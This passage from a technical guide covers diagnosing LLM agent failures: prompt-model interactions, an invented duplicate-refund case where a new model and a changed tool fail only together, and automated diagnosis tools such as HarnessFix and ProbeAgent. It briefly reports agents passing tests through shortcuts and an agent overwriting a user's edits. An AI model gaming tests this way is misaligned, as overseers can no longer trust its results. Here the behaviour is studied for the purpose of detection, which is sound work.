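For the model test, the prompt, harness, tools, permissions and starting records stay the same. The old and new models attempt the same scenarios, with enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. A clear difference shows that the choice of model affects the failure rate in this set-up, but the new model may not be worse in general, and something other than the model may be the right thing to repair.

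Cho's results show how much can depend on the set-up. Cho calls the conditions "harnesses", but they are system prompts, each longer than the last. The light prompt was two lines long. The balanced one added a four-step procedure and a list of allowed files, and the strict one required six stages and described what counted as success. Six models each tried 24 small tasks once under each prompt, 432 runs in all. Four of them scored as follows:

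| Model | Light prompt | Balanced prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5:2B | 0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |

An engineer who tested only with the strict prompt would conclude that Qwen3.5-122B was much better than Gemini, but Gemini scored slightly higher with the light prompt. All 18 of Gemini's failures under the two longer prompts were answers in the wrong format, and it still passed every task in two categories that required edits to files. The engineer would have thought the fix was to switch models, although a shorter prompt would have been enough.

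Each cell has only 24 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 58.3% is about 37% to 78%, and Gemini's lead under the light prompt is only two tasks. The fall from 23 passes to 14 is harder to explain by chance. The models are also old, so the useful finding is that a prompt and a model can work badly together, not which prompt suits which model. Similarly, in Li's experiments on duplicates, the choice of model mattered much more for some faults than for others.

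Developers don't always isolate the model before they blame it. Of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues examined at the boundary between model and harness, developers accepted a change to the harness for 62 and attributed 39 to the model. In another 116, developers discussed the bug but didn't settle on what to repair, and in 38 no developer replied. Even for a single behaviour, ignoring instructions, developers changed the harness in 11 cases and blamed the model in 22.

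Users more often wanted a change to the harness. In one report, Codex had overwritten a user's own edits, and the user proposed that the harness check the file's version before changing it. OpenAI's developer replied that they had tried this and that the model needed to improve. The developer may be right about the model, but the user's files stay unprotected until it improves. The counts record what people repaired or blamed, which may not be what caused the failure.

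### Two changes that fail only together

Sometimes no single change explains a failure. In this invented example, the shop adopts a new model in the same week that the payments company updates `create_refund`. The shop's engineers run all four combinations on the same 200 returns, with the same prompt, harness and simulated faults. They count the runs that end with a duplicate refund:

| | Old tool | New tool |
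|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| New model | 3 of 200 | 38 of 200 |

When the engineer who looks after the model puts the old tool back, duplicates fall from 38 to 3, so the tool seems to be the cause. When the payments company puts the old model back instead, duplicates fall from 38 to 2, so the model seems to be the cause. Both experiments are sound, but neither supports blaming one part alone, because the reductions of 35 and 36 add up to 71, more than the original 38 duplicates.

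If the two changes had acted separately, the engineers would expect about four duplicates: one from the baseline, one more from the new tool and two more from the new model. The other 34 appear only when both are new, an excess of 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 23). Chance doesn't plausibly explain that excess, though it could easily explain the differences among the other three combinations, which produced one, two and three duplicates.

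The pattern also shows why testing each change separately can fail. Adding either change to the baseline makes almost no difference, yet removing either one from the candidate appears to fix the fault. Engineers who see both results should suspect a combination, because a change that caused the fault alone would also produce the failures when added to the baseline.

The engineers next need to find out which part of the new tool the new model handles badly. The saved runs may already show whether the model made two calls or the harness sent one call twice. Suppose the model made two calls in nearly all 38 cases. The update changed three things: the descriptor, the timing of the payment, and the reply, which now reads "accepted" instead of "paid". The engineers can build three versions of the stand-in, each with one of these changed back, and run them with the new model. Forty runs of each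 would be enough for a first look, because a version that still duplicated 19% of refunds would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing no duplicates in 40 runs.

If restoring the old wording of the reply removes the excess, the engineers can test more directly whether the wording is the cause. They freeze the conversation just after the tool's reply, show each model both wordings many times, and count how often each model requests a second refund. If the new model often does so after "accepted" and the old one rarely does, the cause is how the new model interprets the new reply. If neither model requests a second refund, the engineers have to re-examine the descriptor, the timing, or a combination of the two.

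The best repair might be to give each return one idempotency key and have the handler check it, which would make a second request harmless with either model. Even the baseline once paid a refund twice, so the shop already lacked protection against repeats. After the repair, the engineers should rerun all four combinations, because a fix tested only on the worst one could break legitimate refunds in the others.

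Four combinations are practical to test, but the number doubles with each further change. Five changed parts have 32 combinations, which would take 6,400 runs at 200 runs each. Engineers can use fewer runs by adding the changes to the baseline one at a time and removing them from the candidate one at a time. Including the baseline and the candidate, that makes 12 versions and 2,400 runs. This method can miss a fault if two separate combinations both produce it, so the engineers may still have to test some pairs.

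### How accurate is automated diagnosis?

Reading hundreds of transcripts is slow, and several systems now use a model to propose the cause. HarnessFix, which Chen and colleagues tested on the payment-app tasks and three other benchmarks, looks for faults in the harness. It divides the log into steps and records whether each step changed anything. It then links each step to the earlier text it relied on, the rule the harness followed to move on, and the code or prompt behind the step. Finally, it works backwards along these links from the final failure.

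To check the diagnoses, three people labelled 20 failed runs from each of the four benchmarks, 80 in all. The more of these links the system had, the more often it picked the same step as the people:

| What the diagnosing model received | Correct step |
|---|---|
| The raw log | 55.0% |
| Links to the text each step relied on | 70.0% |
| Links to the reason for each step as well | 77.5% |
| Links to the harness's code and prompts as well | 85.0% |

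Agreement on the root cause was 83.8%, up from 53.8% with the raw log. Recording only the conversation therefore makes diagnosis much harder for both people and models.

With only 80 runs, the true figure for the step could be between about 76% and 91%. A more serious limit is that all 80 were failures of the harness, so the test shows how well HarnessFix finds a fault within the harness, but not whether it can tell a harness fault from a faulty tool, model or oracle. Its answers were also checked against human judgement, which can be wrong about the cause even when people agree.

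HarnessFix then edits the harness and keeps an edit only if it reduces the failure on separate tasks without breaking too many others. With GPT-5 mini, task completion rose from 43.3% to 61.7% on research questions and from 36.7% to 43.0% on the application tasks. Without the step that rejects harmful edits, completion reached only 55.6% and 39.3%. The repaired research harness also helped four other models, by 5.5 to 9.5 points, which suggests that at least some of the fault was in the harness. But an edit can help even if the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a harness that keeps a task open until the payment request exists will catch the missing email address whether the model omitted it or the harness dropped it.

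*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested proposed causes more rigorously. Its system collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness, and a model explained each one. For some explanations, the system built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject, data or format. For example, if an agent had analysed a spreadsheet but stopped without saving the report, a new task might ask it to query a database and save the result. The same agent then attempted the new tasks. If the explanation was right and the agent was prone to the error, it should make the error again.

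Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, only 20 met the standard, which required at least three new tasks, with the error recurring in at least two-thirds of them. For another 26, the error recurred less often. For 48 it never recurred, and 25 had too few new tasks to judge. An explanation that sounds convincing for one run therefore often fails to predict what happens in the next.

The 48 may still have been right, because the error may have depended on something specific to the original task, or may be rare. The system normally made three attempts at each new task, or nine attempts across three tasks. An error that occurs in 10% of attempts would be absent from all nine 39% of the time (0.9^9), and one that occurs in 1% would be absent 91% of the time. Recurrence is also limited evidence of the cause. A model decided whether the error was the same, and because the agent's model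 and harness never changed, a recurring error could come from either.

For each of 30 failures, two human annotators judged the description that ProbeAgent had assigned and a similar but wrong one. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the wrong ones. These results support the descriptions of what the agents did, but nobody checked the proposed causes against a known fault.

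The tests were also hard to build. ProbeAgent first kept a new test only if a reference solution passed it and doing nothing failed it. A second review then rejected 638 of the remaining tests, often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. If an automated system writes a test to confirm its own diagnosis, someone should review the test before anyone relies on the result.

On this evidence, engineers can use a model's diagnosis to choose the next experiment. They shouldn't use it to assign blame or decide whether to release, particularly when replaying a few saved calls would identify the cause in minutes.

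### Who repairs the fault, and which version waits?

The result of the tests determines who has to act and what stays out of service. For the shop, the rules might be:

| Cause | Who repairs it | What waits |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle or the test environment | The team that owns the tests | The verdict on the candidate, until a rerun |
| A changed tool contract | The payments company, or the shop if the change is deliberate | The new tool, or the agent's access to it if it is already live |
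| The harness | The software vendor | The new harness |
| The model, with everything else fixed | The AI company, though the shop can change the prompt or add a check | The new model |
| Two changes together | Whoever can add the missing protection, with both owners informed | At least one of the changes |
| Unknown | A named engineer at the shop | The whole candidate |

The shop can keep its old model only while the AI company offers it, and it can't make the payments company restore an old default. It may therefore have to fix a fault it didn't cause, for instance by having the harness reject any refund call without an amount. The shop should still send the supplier the saved call and the two different results, which are much harder to dismiss than a complaint that the agent misbehaved.

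When two changes fail together, holding back either one removes most of the failures. The shop can release whichever it needs more urgently, but it has to test the exact combination that will run. In the invented example, none of the four combinations passes, because each one, including the baseline, produced at least one duplicate refund, which violates a hard condition. Staff should approve refunds until the shop has added protection against duplicates.

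If the oracle is faulty, an engineer needs to repair the test and rerun it, because overruling the oracle reveals nothing about the candidate. The same oracle may also have wrongly passed other runs. Patodiya found such a fault by planting 12 errors in tool results. The oracle caught 11 but missed one in which the text of two attached files had been swapped. After the repair, it caught all 12 new errors and accepted all 12 harmless changes. When Patodiya applied the repaired oracle to the original recordings, the number of differences between frameworks rose from 11 to 13, and one earlier finding no longer held.

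Rescoring was enough there because the recordings contained everything the new oracle needed. If the stand-in payment system was at fault, the shop needs new runs, because the agent was responding to false replies. The shop also needs to rescore or rerun the baseline in the same way as the candidate, so that both are held to the same standard.

The hardest decision comes when a violation of a hard condition is real and nobody can explain it. Suppose that in one of 3,000 test runs the agent paid a customer twice for the same return, and the team has checked every step without reproducing the fault. A fault this rare would fail to appear in 200 new runs about 94% of the time, so a clean rerun is weak evidence of a fluke, though the team will be under pressure to call it one. At 2,000 returns a day, the agent could pay a customer twice about every day and a half.

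The candidate therefore stays blocked. The team can lift the block without finding the cause if it makes the effect impossible, for example by having the handler refuse any payment above the amount still owed. The team then has to show that replaying the saved requests from the failed run produces a single payment, and that a scripted agent that repeats every call can't produce a second one.
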